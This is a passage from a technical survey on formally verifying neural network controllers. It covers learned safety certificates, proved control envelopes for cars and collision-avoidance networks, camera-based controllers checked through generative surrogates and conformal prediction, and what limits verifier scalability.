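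Close to the target, the required decrease is almost zero, so even a tiny error in the bounds prevents a proof. For continuous time, Li and colleagues leave out a small set around the target. They then prove that every run enters this set in finite time and stays there, which is slightly weaker than proving convergence to the target.

### Training a network as the certificate

An engineer can derive the spare distance from school physics, but finding a certificate for a drone or a robot arm is much harder. Older methods search only among functions of a chosen form. According to the survey *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* (2022), linear programming methods need a person to choose the function's building blocks, and sum-of-squares methods need polynomial equations of motion. A neural network, separate from the controller, can represent the certificate without either restriction. It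 takes a state and outputs the value of $B$ or $V$, and training penalises it wherever a sampled state violates a condition. *Data-Driven Certificate Synthesis* (2025) trains networks this way for discrete-time systems, including certificates that the system reaches a goal while avoiding an unsafe region.

A certificate that satisfies the conditions at the sampled states may still violate them in between, so a verifier checks the trained certificate over the whole region of interest. If it finds a state that violates a condition, the training program adds that state to its data and adjusts the network, and the verifier checks again. This loop is called counterexample-guided inductive synthesis. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) describes it as surprisingly effective on many kinds of problem, given how imprecise the learning step is. The final proof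 is still sound because it depends only on the verifier. The loop may never produce a valid certificate, though, in which case the safety of the system remains unresolved.

In discrete time, the verifier can chain the controller, the plant's equations and the certificate into one function and bound it like a single network. Continuous time is harder because the condition contains the certificate's gradient, which is a product of matrices, one for each layer. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) extends CROWN's linear bounds to these products. Its program divides the state space into triangles, or their higher-dimensional equivalents, and if one stays undecided, splits it along its longest edge. Most of the splitting happens near the boundary of the invariant and where the condition only just holds.

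Vertovec and colleagues' method took 1.7 seconds on one certificate with two layers of 64 neurons, while the SMT solver dReal took 635 seconds. Their method also verified a certificate with layers of 128, 256 and 128 neurons in 145 seconds, but dReal ran out of time. The number of neurons doesn't predict the difficulty well, since another certificate with two layers of 64 neurons took their method 36 minutes and required about 3 million regions.

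Two problem sets in the 2026 verification competition concern certificates, and both use small networks. One of them, cersyve, is described by Ladner and colleagues and has nine control tasks with two to six state variables. Its networks have 1,000 to 4,000 parameters, including the plant and the controller. The verifier must show, over the whole bounded state space, that the certificate excludes the unsafe states and that its set is invariant. Six of its 12 competition problems had valid certificates and six had invalid ones, and α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and vibecheck solved all 12.

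A second set of problems concerns Lyapunov functions for a drone that moves in a vertical plane and has six state variables. α,β-CROWN and vibecheck solved all 80 problems, proving 68 and refuting 12, while no other tool solved more than 9. To keep the problems simple, the set replaces the drone's equations of motion with a small ReLU network trained to imitate them. The proofs therefore hold for this network, and extending them to the original equations would require a bound on the difference between the two.

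Training can also make a certificate easier to verify. The bounds that α,β-CROWN computes are differentiable, so a training program can improve the bounds themselves instead of only the values at sampled states. The program keeps a list of boxes that cover the state space and splits any box whose bound will not become good enough. Li and colleagues report that on a planar drone this produced a model that was 5 times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples.

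### Proving a rule, then checking the network against it

For cars and aircraft, control engineers often already know which actions are safe. Teuber and colleagues use this knowledge instead of training a certificate. They start from a control envelope, a rule that specifies which actions are safe in each state but not which one to take. People prove the envelope safe once, and a verifier then checks that the network never violates it.

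The proof of the envelope uses differential dynamic logic, a language for reasoning about programs that interact with physical motion. Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, illustrate it with a deliberately simple car. The car is at position $p$, the controller sets its velocity $v$ directly and acts at least every $T$ seconds, and $p$ must stay positive. The envelope allows any velocity with $p + Tv > 0$. In slightly simplified notation, the safety claim is

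$$p > 0 \;\rightarrow\; \big[\,(v := *;\;\; ?(p + Tv > 0);\;\; p' = v \text{ for at most } T \text{ seconds})^*\,\big]\;\; p > 0.$$

Here $v := *$ means that $v$ may take any value, and the question mark keeps only the values that pass the test. The star outside the round brackets repeats the whole sequence any number of times. The square brackets mean that what follows holds after every possible run. The invariant is $p > 0$. If $p$ and $p + Tv$ are both positive now, then $p$ stays positive at every moment in between, because the car moves at constant velocity. KeYmaera X, an interactive theorem prover, checks such proofs and can also handle differential equations that have no closed-form solution.

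To check a controller against the envelope, a method called ModelPlex turns the envelope into a formula that compares the values before and after a control decision. For this car, the essential part is $p + Tv^+ > 0$, where $v^+$ is the velocity the controller has just chosen. A runtime monitor can evaluate this formula while the car is driving and overrule any choice that violates it. Teuber and colleagues' method, VerSAILLE, instead uses the formula to verify the network before deployment.

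VerSAILLE asks a network verifier to find a state $x$ that is inside the invariant and in which the network $g$ chooses an action that the formula does not allow:

$$\text{invariant}(x) \;\wedge\; \neg\,\text{allowed}\big(x, g(x)\big).$$

For the simple car this becomes $p > 0 \,\wedge\, p + T\,g(p) \le 0$. Suppose the network computes $g(p) = -5p$. If the controller acts every $T = 0.1$ seconds, $p + T\,g(p)$ equals $0.5p$, which is positive for every positive $p$, so no state satisfies the condition. If it acts only every 0.25 seconds, the expression equals $-0.25p$, and every positive $p$ is a counterexample.

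If no such state exists, the system is safe for an unlimited time. The system starts in the invariant, so the network's first action is allowed. The proof of the envelope shows that any allowed action keeps the system safe until the next decision and leaves it in the invariant. The network's next action is therefore also allowed, and so on. The query needs neither a time horizon nor the equations of motion, because the proof of the envelope already covers both. The verifier analyses the network only once, as in an ordinary open-loop problem.

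Without the restriction to the invariant, every network would fail, because in some states a crash is already unavoidable.

### When the rule contains squares

Prebet and colleagues proved an envelope for a car following another on a single lane. It assumes that the front car may brake as hard as possible at any moment, while the rear car can count only on its weakest braking. Write $D$ for the distance between the cars' positions, $L$ for a car's length, $v_r$ and $v_f$ for the speeds of the rear and front car, $b_{\min}$ for the rear car's weakest braking and $b_{\max}$ for the front car's strongest. The main condition of the invariant is that the rear car can still stop in time:

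$$D + \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}} \;>\; \frac{v_r^2}{2b_{\min}} + L.$$

The rear car may keep its current speed until the next decision only if the condition holds with $v_r T$ added to the right-hand side. This term is the distance the rear car covers before it can start to brake. Suppose both cars brake at 5 m/s², the controller acts once a second and a car is 5 metres long. If the rear car drives at 30 m/s and the front car at 20 m/s, the invariant requires a distance of more than 55 metres, and keeping the current speed requires more than 85. Between 55 and 85 metres, a network that keeps its speed breaks the rule, even though a crash is still avoidable.

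The squared speeds are a problem for most network verifiers, which accept only linear conditions. Realistic envelopes also combine many conditions with "and" and "or". For the aircraft study below, a straightforward rewriting could produce up to 39 trillion simple queries. Teuber and colleagues' Mosaic algorithm needed about 19,000.

Mosaic encloses each curved condition between straight lines, divides the inputs into regions that don't overlap, and passes the resulting linear queries to an existing verifier. Some of the counterexamples exist only because of the straight-line approximation. A ReLU network is a single affine map on a small enough region, so to remove these false counterexamples, Mosaic replaces the network with that map on each counterexample region and uses an SMT solver to check the original curved condition exactly. The method is complete, and the exact check is usually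 easy because it has only as many unknowns as the network has inputs.

### Two of eight collision avoidance networks

Teuber and colleagues tested the method on networks that advise pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. Each previous advisory has its own network, with six hidden layers of 45 neurons, or 270 ReLUs, which was the largest size they had verified. Other researchers had already proved an envelope for this task in differential dynamic logic. The study covered encounters with an intruder in level flight, up to 8,000 feet above or below and between 6 and 40 seconds before a possible near collision.

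Two of the eight networks, those used when the previous advisory was "do not climb" or "do not descend", passed in about 20 minutes each. For the "do not climb" network, the linear approximation returned false counterexamples, so the proof depended on Mosaic's exact check. The other six networks are unsafe. Finding all their counterexample regions took between 3.7 and 5.5 hours per network, and each had between 5,259 and 49,428 regions. In one case, the network advised a climb, then reversed to a steep descent, which led to a near collision 6 seconds later.

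The number of regions does not measure how often a network would fail in flight, since a region can be tiny. The two proofs also do not cover intruders that climb or descend, and a partial search by Teuber and colleagues found counterexamples for the same two networks in that case. The proofs leave out the advisory "clear of conflict" as well, following the earlier work on the envelope. They therefore show that the climb and descent advice is safe, but not that the networks give advice when it is needed, so a network that always answered "clear of conflict" would pass.

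Even so, 270 ReLUs is large for a property that covers the whole operating range. Teuber and colleagues report that comparable work on unlimited-time safety handled networks of at most 30 neurons. They also found that approximation errors prevented the closed-loop tools they compared from guaranteeing safety for an unlimited time. Near the boundary of the invariant, only a few actions are safe, so a small over-approximation can make a safe network appear to leave the invariant. The intervals between 0.4 and 0.8 in the first example show the same effect.

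### A car that passed every test

Prebet and colleagues applied the method to a published case study of highway driving, in which a network chooses between braking, holding its speed and accelerating. Their first network failed verification, with 14,917 counterexample regions. They then simulated 1,000 runs from states inside the invariant, with the front car making an emergency stop, and the car controlled by the network crashed in 99.6 per cent of them. With the ModelPlex formula running as a monitor, none of the runs ended in a crash.

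The researchers attribute the failure to the simulator. Its front cars rarely brake hard, so the network had little chance to learn how to respond. In a second attempt, they made emergency stops common during training and started most runs inside the invariant. They also used a smaller network, with two layers of 16 neurons, because verification time grows exponentially with network size. This network had no crashes in 1,000 test runs behind a braking car, but the verifier still found 11,059 counterexample regions. Simulations started from those regions produced 8,713 crashes behind a braking car.

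The study also found differences between the simulator and the written specification. In the simulator's default setting, the "brake" action lowers a target speed by 5 m/s. If the car is travelling at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s, "braking" lowers the target to 15 m/s and the car speeds up. A proof based on the specification would not have applied to the networks supplied with the case study, so Prebet and colleagues trained their own networks that control acceleration directly.

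Full braking would not have prevented 40 of the crashes behind a braking car or 181 of those in ordinary traffic, although the proof rules out such crashes. The simulator's coarse time steps caused them, and they disappeared with finer steps. The stepwise equations of the braking example have a similar error. They keep the old speed for the whole of each step, so full braking uses up about a centimetre of spare distance every 0.05 seconds, although in continuous motion it uses up none.

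This route needs more human work at the start than training a certificate does. KeYmaera X checks each part of the highway proof in under two minutes, but people had to find the envelope and the invariant first. The proof then covers any values of the braking strength, reaction time and speed limit that satisfy its assumptions, and the same envelope can be used for every network that performs the same task. Teuber and colleagues say the obstacle to further case studies is the lack of networks that are actually safe for an unlimited time.

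## What can be proved about networks that work from camera images?

The controllers in the last two sections receive distances, speeds and angles. A camera-based controller receives pixels, so a closed-loop proof also needs a description of the pictures the camera can take.

### Changing the pixels one by one

A local robustness proof covers every image that differs from a given picture by at most $\delta$ in each pixel. This includes faint sensor noise and slight changes made by an attacker. Weather and camera movement cause much larger changes, but in far more regular patterns.

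Suppose a pixel's value runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and a thin fog replaces each value $p$ with $0.9p + 0.08$. Black pixels rise by 0.08 and white ones fall by 0.02. A proof with $\delta = 0.08$ would cover this fog, but it would also have to cover every other pattern of changes up to that size, including the ones an attacker would pick. The network may fail on a pattern that no fog produces. A proof with a smaller $\delta$ wouldn't cover this fog. Real fog also thickens with distance, and glare can turn part of a picture completely white.

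Camera movement is even harder to cover. If a white line one pixel wide moves sideways by one pixel, some pixels change from 0 to 1 and others from 1 to 0. A proof that limits the change in each pixel to $\delta$ needs $\delta = 1$ to cover this, and that allows every possible picture. A proof about small changes to one picture does not cover a new scene.

### Moving the camera or an object

A verifier can describe the movement itself instead of giving each pixel its own range of values. For example, if a row of black pixels contains one white pixel and the picture shifts right by $s$ pixels, with $s$ between 0 and 1, linear interpolation changes the white pixel's value to $1 - s$ and its right-hand neighbour's to $s$. Separate ranges would let the two values add up to anything from 0 to 2, while the formulas in $s$ keep the sum at exactly 1. Keeping the link between state and action in a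 control loop rules out impossible combinations in the same way.

Rotations lead to more complicated formulas. The DeepG method encloses each pixel's value between two linear functions of the rotation angle, or of other parameters that describe the movement. It samples movements to find good bounds, then refines them until they hold for the whole range of movements.

DeepG applies one movement to the entire picture, but objects in a scene move separately. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, therefore give each object its own movement. One of their examples is a robot arm with two links. The first link's pixels rotate about the pivot, while the second link's pixels rotate by their own angle and also shift with the end of the first. If an object of colour $c$ covers a share $\alpha$ of a pixel whose background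 colour is $b$, the pixel's value is

$$y = \alpha c + (1 - \alpha)\, b.$$

The verifier bounds $\alpha$ and $c$ for each object, combines them into bounds on the whole picture, and passes these through the controller and the equations of motion. The resulting range of angles gives the bounds for the next picture.

No part of this image model is trained. If the scene consists of flat shapes on a fixed background, the reachable set contains every state that can occur. This condition holds for the simulated pendulums and arms on which Estornell and colleagues tried the method, but not for a street, where an approaching car reveals more detail and casts shadows. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, observe that geometric image models work well for runway landings and lane keeping but work poorly in less orderly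 surroundings.

### A generator in place of the camera

Researchers train a perception surrogate for scenes that nobody can describe by hand. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) introduced this approach for an aircraft taxiing along a runway. (This is Sydney Katz, not the Guy Katz of *Reluplex*.) The surrogate came from a conditional generative adversarial network (conditional GAN), a pair of networks trained against each other. The generator produces an image for a given state, and the discriminator is trained to distinguish generated images from those in the training data. The generator also receives a few extra numbers, called latents, so that it can produce different images for the same state.

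If $G$ is the generator, $C$ the perception network with its controller, and $f$ the plant, one step of the system is

$$s \to f\big(s,\; C(G(s, z))\big), \qquad z \in Z,$$

where $s$ is the state and $Z$ is the range of the latents. The pictures are now an intermediate layer of one larger network. In the taxiing system, its input shrinks from 128 pixels to four numbers: the aircraft's offset from the centreline, its heading error and two latents. The methods for controllers that receive the state directly then apply.

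The training data were 10,000 flight simulator images, all taken on one 200-metre stretch of runway and reduced to 8 by 16 grey pixels. Katz and colleagues considered aircraft starting up to 10 metres from the centreline with a heading error of up to 10 degrees. Within 16 seconds the reachable set shrank to a small region near the centre of the runway and then stopped changing. That region is an invariant, so the result holds for unlimited time.

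The proof holds only for images this generator can produce. The researchers trained a second generator that produced only the gaps between the centreline's dashes, so a proof using it would have excluded every image with a visible dash. To detect such omissions, they used a network verifier to find the closest image the generator can produce to each training image. They also narrowed the range of the latents from ±1 to ±0.8, because the generator often produced faulty images near the edges of the range. This kept unrealistic images out of the proof, but it also meant that the researchers chose how much variation the proof covers.

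### Why a car that barely moves seemed to crash

The taxiing proof divided the states into a grid, bounded the steering angle for each cell, and rounded the next states outwards to whole cells. Bounding the angle and rounding the states both lose precision. In *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, Cai, Fan and Bak reduced the loss from bounding by adding the system's dynamics to the network. They reduced the loss from rounding by chaining several control steps into one larger network, so that rounding happens less often. With two steps chained, the final region in the taxiing problem shrank from 661 cells to 240.

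Their emergency braking problem shows how damaging the rounding can be. It covers distances up to 60 metres and speeds up to 30 m/s with 10,000 cells, each 0.6 metres by 0.3 m/s. A car in the slowest row moves at most 1.5 centimetres per step, but rounding can put it in the next cell, up to 60 centimetres closer. Without braking, the car loses only about 0.13 m/s per step, less than the height of a cell, so after rounding it may still have its old speed. In the analysis, the car can therefore reach the obstacle from any distance after enough steps, although the real car would have stopped almost immediately.

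Cai and colleagues could not prove any cell safe when they analyzed one step at a time. They proved 384 cells safe by chaining two steps and 2,669 by chaining three. Simulations found crashes in another 3,463 cells, which left 3,868 unresolved. Longer chains took too much computation.

Slowing the controller from 20 decisions a second to 10 made the proof easier. The car moves further between roundings, and only 7.4 per cent of the cells stayed unresolved. The slower controller is slightly worse at braking, and the number of cells with a crash in simulation rose by 1.7 per cent.

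### Giving the latents a meaning

A GAN's latents have no physical meaning. The braking generator has four latents, each between −0.01 and 0.01, and nobody can translate that range into weather or lighting. The range can also make the generated images vary much more than real ones, which loosens the bounds.

Geng and colleagues removed the latents. Their surrogate is a deterministic world model that generates one image for each state. Its training penalises errors most in the parts of the image that affect the controller, and also penalises any difference between the controller's actions on the generated and original images. On a cart that balances a pole, the bounds on the safety margin were 69 times narrower than with a GAN. However, a proof with this surrogate does not cover variation in lighting or anything else that the state leaves out.

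Akinwande and colleagues, whose braking equations the first section uses, kept the latents but tied them to physical quantities. In their world model for colour pictures, the only latent is the height of the sun, from 0 to 90 degrees. The state fixes the geometry of the picture. The sun's height $z$ then rescales and shifts each channel $h$ of the picture, and of the layer before it:

$$h \to (1 + \gamma(z))\, h + \beta(z),$$

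where $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are affine functions that the model learns. A verifier can bound this product, and the other layers are of kinds that standard tools already handle. A proof now covers every height of the sun in a stated range. It even lets the sun jump between one picture and the next, which is more than a real car needs.

The model trains in about 30 seconds and has fewer than 29,000 parameters, compared with 3.86 million for the colour GAN for the same problem. It is also more faithful, scoring 0.823 on held-out pictures to the GAN's 0.489 on a standard measure of structural similarity, where 1 is a perfect match.

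### The 10,000 braking cells

Akinwande and colleagues also built a new verification procedure. For each cell, it first samples starting states and latents to look for a crash. If it finds none, it tries forward analysis, then splits the cell into smaller pieces, then chains several steps, and finally combines forward and backward analysis.

| Pictures and surrogate | Procedure | Verified | Falsified | Unresolved |
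|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale, GAN | Cai and colleagues | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 |
| Greyscale, same GAN | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 |
| Colour, world model | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 |

On greyscale pictures, the new procedure resolved every cell in 1,043 GPU-hours. It used the original GAN, so the improvement comes entirely from the procedure, not the new kind of surrogate. Backward analysis proved 3,774 cells, more than all the other methods combined. The first 80 per cent of the cells took 160 hours, and the last 20 per cent took about 880.

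A falsified cell contains at least one starting state that leads to a crash, though others in it may be safe. Better networks could not prevent most of these crashes. According to the braking equations, about 3,300 of the 10,000 cells contain a state from which even full braking comes too late.

On colour pictures, the procedure resolved over 80 per cent of the cells in 550 GPU-hours. It had not yet tried 1,822 of the 1,825 unresolved cells, so the number unresolved is little indication of how hard they are. Akinwande and colleagues expect the whole problem to take about 3,600 hours if the remaining work follows the greyscale pattern. Their colour results are the first at 20 decisions a second, though Cai and colleagues had already verified 5,707 cells of a version that makes 10 decisions a second.

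The colour result comes with a change to the system. The original perception network uses attention, a mechanism that weighs parts of the picture against each other, and nobody yet has an efficient way to bound it. Akinwande and colleagues replaced it with a convolutional network. They then compared three perception networks by how many cells the procedure could verify in 10 GPU-hours:

| Perception network | Parameters | Cells verified | Mean distance error |
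|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 98,000 | 120 | 0.384 m |
| Attention, small | 112,000 | 55 | 0.383 m |
| Attention, original size | 1,730,000 | 10 | 0.166 m |

A network with attention has fewer than half as many verified cells as a convolutional network of equal size and accuracy. The original network is by far the hardest to verify, but it measures distance more than twice as accurately as either, so an engineer who chooses the convolutional network to obtain a proof must accept less accurate distance measurements.

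### Assuming a bound on the error

A perception contract avoids modelling pictures. It states how wrong the estimate may be in each state, and a verifier proves the controller safe for every error within that bound. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, define it as a map $M$ from each true state $x$ to a set of permitted estimates. For an invariant $R$ and a range of environments $E$, it must satisfy

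$$\begin{aligned}
\text{conformance:}\quad & h(x, e) \in M(x) && \text{for all } x \in R,\ e \in E,\\
\text{correctness:}\quad & f(x, g(y)) \in R && \text{for all } x \in R,\ y \in M(x),
\end{aligned}$$

where $h$ is the camera with its perception network, $g$ is the controller and $f$ is the plant.

In the braking example, suppose the contract allows an error of 1 metre, the car drives at up to 20 m/s, and the controller brakes fully whenever the estimated distance exceeds the stopping distance by 2 metres or less. If the controller doesn't brake, the spare distance (the true distance minus the stopping distance) is more than 1 metre. The car travels at most 1 metre before the next decision, so the spare distance stays positive. If the controller does brake, the spare distance stays constant. A positive spare distance is therefore an invariant, which proves the controller correct under this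 contract without analysing any images.

The proof does not cover conformance, which still involves the camera. Researchers have used contracts for lane keeping, drone landing and formation flight. They learn the bound from data and test conformance on further data.

Miao and colleagues use the contract while the system is running. The car's true state can't be observed directly, so they reverse the map to find the states that could have produced the current estimate. If the error is at most one metre, an estimate of 30 metres means the true distance is between 29 and 31. The controller then acts on the most dangerous of these states, here 29 metres. If the perception network conforms to the contract, this provably keeps the system inside the invariant.

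The experiments used a simulated cruise control that also keeps the car in its lane, with three tracks, six kinds of weather and three controllers. With perfect perception, all 54 combinations were safe. With two widely used perception networks, only the nine combinations in clear weather were safe. The other 45, in varying amounts of rain and fog, ended in a collision or a lane departure. The correction made 33 of those 45 safe and lengthened the journeys by an average of 2.8 per cent. In the other 12, the true state was at some point outside the set that the correction considered. On test data, the true state was outside the set for almost 9 per cent of the estimates, so the assumption behind the theorem often failed.

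### Replacing the bound with a probability

If no strict bound on the perception network's error holds, verifiers can use error frequencies instead. They divide the true states into a few classes and count how often the network gives each answer in each class. These frequencies form a probabilistic abstraction, which replaces the camera and the network in the model of the system. A program called a probabilistic model checker then computes the chance that the system fails within a given number of steps.

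The frequencies come from a limited number of pictures, so they are uncertain too. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a range for each frequency. If a network misjudges 20 of 1,000 pictures, for example, a 95 per cent confidence interval for its error rate runs from about 1.2 to 3.1 per cent. The model checker assumes the worst value in each range. The result is a guarantee that, with confidence $1 - \alpha$ in the data, a run is safe with probability at least $1 - \beta$.

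Another step checks whether the model still applies in a new environment. Peper and colleagues use new data to compute the probability $1 - \gamma$ that the new error rates lie within the old ranges. If the network misjudges 50 of 1,000 pictures in another town, that probability is well below 1 per cent for the range above. The system may still be safe there, but the old analysis no longer supports that conclusion. According to Peper and colleagues, earlier work on contracts and abstractions gave no guarantee when the visual conditions changed.

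The model samples the environment independently at every step, which may be its weakest assumption for driving. With an error rate of 3 per cent, ten independent errors in a row would almost never happen. But fog or a dirty lens affects many consecutive images, so ten errors in a row can be almost as likely as one.

### What conformal prediction promises

Conformal prediction turns a single estimate into a set that contains the truth with a chosen probability. Suppose an engineer has 99 pictures with known distances that the network did not see in training. The engineer sorts the network's 99 errors by size and finds that the 95th smallest is 1.2 metres. For a new picture from the same source, the error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. It is therefore at most 1.2 metres with a probability of at least 95 per cent. In general,

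$$P\big[\, s \in \hat\rho(o) \,\big] \ge 1 - \alpha,$$

where $o$ is the new picture, $s$ the true state and $\hat\rho(o)$ the predicted set. The argument works for any network, however bad, but a bad network produces large sets.

The guarantee is an average over all pictures, so if one picture in ten shows fog, the sets could miss the true value in half of the foggy pictures and still reach 95 per cent overall. It also applies to only one picture at a time. At 20 pictures a second, even a 99.5 per cent guarantee allows an average of one miss every 10 seconds. A braking run in the problem above can last 238 steps. The simplest way to cover all of them together with 99 per cent probability is to divide the allowed 1 per cent chance of a miss equally among the steps, which requires almost 24,000 calibration pictures.

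*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) describes a shield that lets a controller take an action only if it is safe enough for every state in such a set. The researchers tested it on a simulated robot that follows a taxiway, with 15 possible combinations of position and heading. When they raised the probability that the set contains the true state, the robot less often left the taxiway or turned too far. But the sets grew, so the robot more often had no permitted action.

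The guarantee requires that new pictures come from the same distribution as the calibration pictures. A change in the weather breaks this condition, and the shield can break it too. Scarbro and colleagues point out that the calibration pictures come from a robot that chooses actions at random, while a shielded robot chooses differently and so photographs different parts of the taxiway. They suggest repeating the calibration with new pictures collected with the shield in place, but leave to future work whether this would establish the safety guarantee they want.

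### Does a proof about a surrogate apply to a real camera?

A proof that uses a perception surrogate applies to a car that sees generated images, not to one that uses a real camera. Akinwande and colleagues concede that "no formal guarantee relates the surrogate to the camera it replaces". The taxiing and braking surrogates also learned from simulators, so even one that copied its simulator perfectly could differ from a real camera.

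Cai and colleagues reply that safety with a surrogate doesn't guarantee safety in the real world, but allows an analysis that goes beyond simulation and testing. This is a fair defence of using the method to look for failures, since the proof covers every image the generator can produce. Akinwande and colleagues also cite work in which failures found in a world model occurred in real systems. This supports using surrogates to find failures, but for a safety claim, every failure of the real system must also appear in the surrogate.

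The available measurements don't establish that. On held-out pictures, the colour world model's root-mean-square error was 0.118 on a scale from 0 to 1. Switching about 14 of a picture's 1,024 pixels from black to white would produce the same error. Most of the error is probably a slight blur over the whole picture, but a distant car can take up fewer than 14 pixels in a picture this small.

Comparing what the controller does is more informative. Geng and colleagues ran their braking controller with simulator pictures and with surrogate pictures, and the two runs differed by an average of 4.45 per cent of the range of each state variable. On a 60-metre range that would be 2.7 metres, more than the margin in the contract example. When they gave agreement a very large weight in training, the runs still matched closely but the pictures got much worse. They note that the surrogate then fits the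 given controller and not the camera.

Akinwande and colleagues plan to train the generator on real pictures, which would remove the need for a simulator. Extending a proof to the real camera would still require a bound on how much real pictures differ from generated ones. If every real picture were within a distance $r$ of one the generator can produce, a proof that also covered all pixel changes up to $r$ would apply to the real camera. Katz and colleagues proposed combining generated images and pixel changes in this way. But with errors as large as those above, $r$ would probably be too large for any proof to succeed.

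A bound on the distance estimate looks more practical. An engineer could drive a real car with a laser scanner and record how far the network's estimates fall outside the range that the surrogate predicts for each true distance. Conformal prediction would turn these records into a margin, and the closed-loop proof would use the range widened by this margin. The result would apply to the real camera, but only with some probability and only in conditions like those of the test drives.

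## How large a network can be verified, and what sets the limit?

The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to whether a proof will succeed. At the 2026 verification competition, α,β-CROWN proved 15 properties of an image classifier with 138 million parameters, each in less than half a minute. Verification of the colour version of the camera-based braking problem was still unfinished after 550 GPU-hours, although its perception network has only 98,000 parameters.

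The table shows how α,β-CROWN, the winner, did on ten of the problem sets that Ladner and colleagues describe, with the largest networks first. The inputs are the values that can vary.

| Problem set | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Falsified | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Image generators for a car camera | 0.5–68 million | 5 | 8 | 12 | 1 |
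| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000–67 million | 2 | 20 | 12 | 0 |
| Networks for databases and video streaming | 33,000–37 million | 1–308 | 194 | 0 | 0 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
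| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Lyapunov function for a drone | 275 | 6 | 68 | 12 | 0 |

In each VGG-16 problem, the verifier checks whether limited changes to chosen pixels in one photograph can change the classifier's answer. Some problems vary a single pixel and others vary the whole picture. Of the 18 proofs, 15 took between 9 and 26 seconds, and the other three took 1,051 to 1,103 seconds. Together they cover limited changes to at most 18 photographs.

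The other very large networks have few inputs. The lattice networks are synthetic, and most of their weights are zero. The verifier checks whether their output always stays above or below a randomly chosen number. For the image generators, it checks that the generated picture shows a car at about the requested distance, for a small range of requested distances. The database networks estimate, for example, where a record is stored, and the verifier bounds the error.

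At the other end of the table, PyRAT proved none of the 68 true properties of the 275-parameter network but proved 15 of the 18 for VGG-16. Part of the reason is the time limit, which averaged about 27 seconds for each Lyapunov problem and 1,200 seconds for each VGG-16 problem.

### What makes a proof expensive

Verification takes a lot of computation mainly because of unstable neurons, which are on for some allowed inputs and off for others. A verifier can treat all other neurons exactly.

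Suppose a neuron in the first layer reads all 3,072 values of a small colour picture, with weights that average 0.02 in size. If each value may change by $\delta$, the neuron's pre-activation can change by up to $3072 \times 0.02 \times \delta$, or about $61\delta$. That is 0.24 for $\delta = 1/255$, the smallest step in brightness, and 1.93 for $\delta = 8/255$. If the pre-activation is 0.5 on the original picture, the neuron is certain to stay on in the first case but is unstable in the second. More inputs and wider input ranges therefore both increase the computation needed for verification, and the wider ranges then make more neurons unstable in later layers.

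Even a large network can be easy to verify if the input set is narrow enough. One problem set contains indoor-object classifiers with up to 7.4 million parameters, and the verifier α,β-CROWN proved 93 of its 100 properties. The camera in these problems moves by only about a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by only about 0.00025 degrees.

The ReluSplitter problem set shows the effect of unstable neurons on their own. Its authors rewrite a network so that it computes the same function with more unstable neurons. For example, if $z$ lies between 1 and 3, a ReLU simply passes it on. The same value can also be written as

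$$z = 2 + \text{ReLU}(z - 2) - \text{ReLU}(2 - z),$$

and now both units are unstable. With a lower slope of 0.5, the linear relaxation allows values up to $z + 0.5$ where the original neuron was exact. On a mixture of 120 original and rewritten problems, α,β-CROWN and vibecheck decided all of them, NeuralSAT 108, PyRAT 94 and NNV 57.

The activation function matters too. As the range of a ReLU's input shrinks, so does the gap between its bounding lines. The traffic sign classifiers instead use the sign function, which jumps from −1 to 1 at zero. If the input can be on either side of zero, the output can be −1 or 1 however narrow the range is. No verifier proved any property of these networks. The verifiers' limitations may not fully explain this, because α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36 of the 45 properties.

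Global properties are harder to verify than local ones because few neurons are stable over the whole operating range, and some of these properties require analyzing two networks at once. CORA decided 184 of the 186 ordinary ACAS Xu problems and vibecheck decided all 186, but they decided only 32 and 38, respectively, of the 50 problems in a set that compares pairs of ACAS Xu networks with the same structure. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) adapts zonotopes, which are well established for local properties, to global ones.

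The small cersyve certificates from the section on unlimited time also have to hold over a whole state space, and NNV decided only 5 of the 12. Errors also build up from step to step in a control loop, and no controller at the sister competition had more than a thousand neurons.

### The worst case

If a proof needs the sign of each of $n$ unstable neurons, branch and bound ends with $2^n$ cases. Ten neurons give 1,024 cases and 20 give about a million. A verifier that settles a million cases a second would take about 36 years for 50 neurons. A thousand times as much hardware would handle only ten more neurons in the same time.

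Many of these cases may contain no inputs, especially when the network has few inputs. Each neuron in the first layer divides the input space along a flat boundary, and $n$ such boundaries in $d$ dimensions create at most

$$\binom{n}{0} + \binom{n}{1} + \dots + \binom{n}{d}$$

regions. The first layer of an ACAS Xu network has 50 neurons and 5 inputs, so at most about 2.4 million of its $10^{15}$ combinations of on and off can occur. With 50 or more inputs, all of them can.

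The 2017 paper Reluplex proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, which here would be an input that violates the property. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP.

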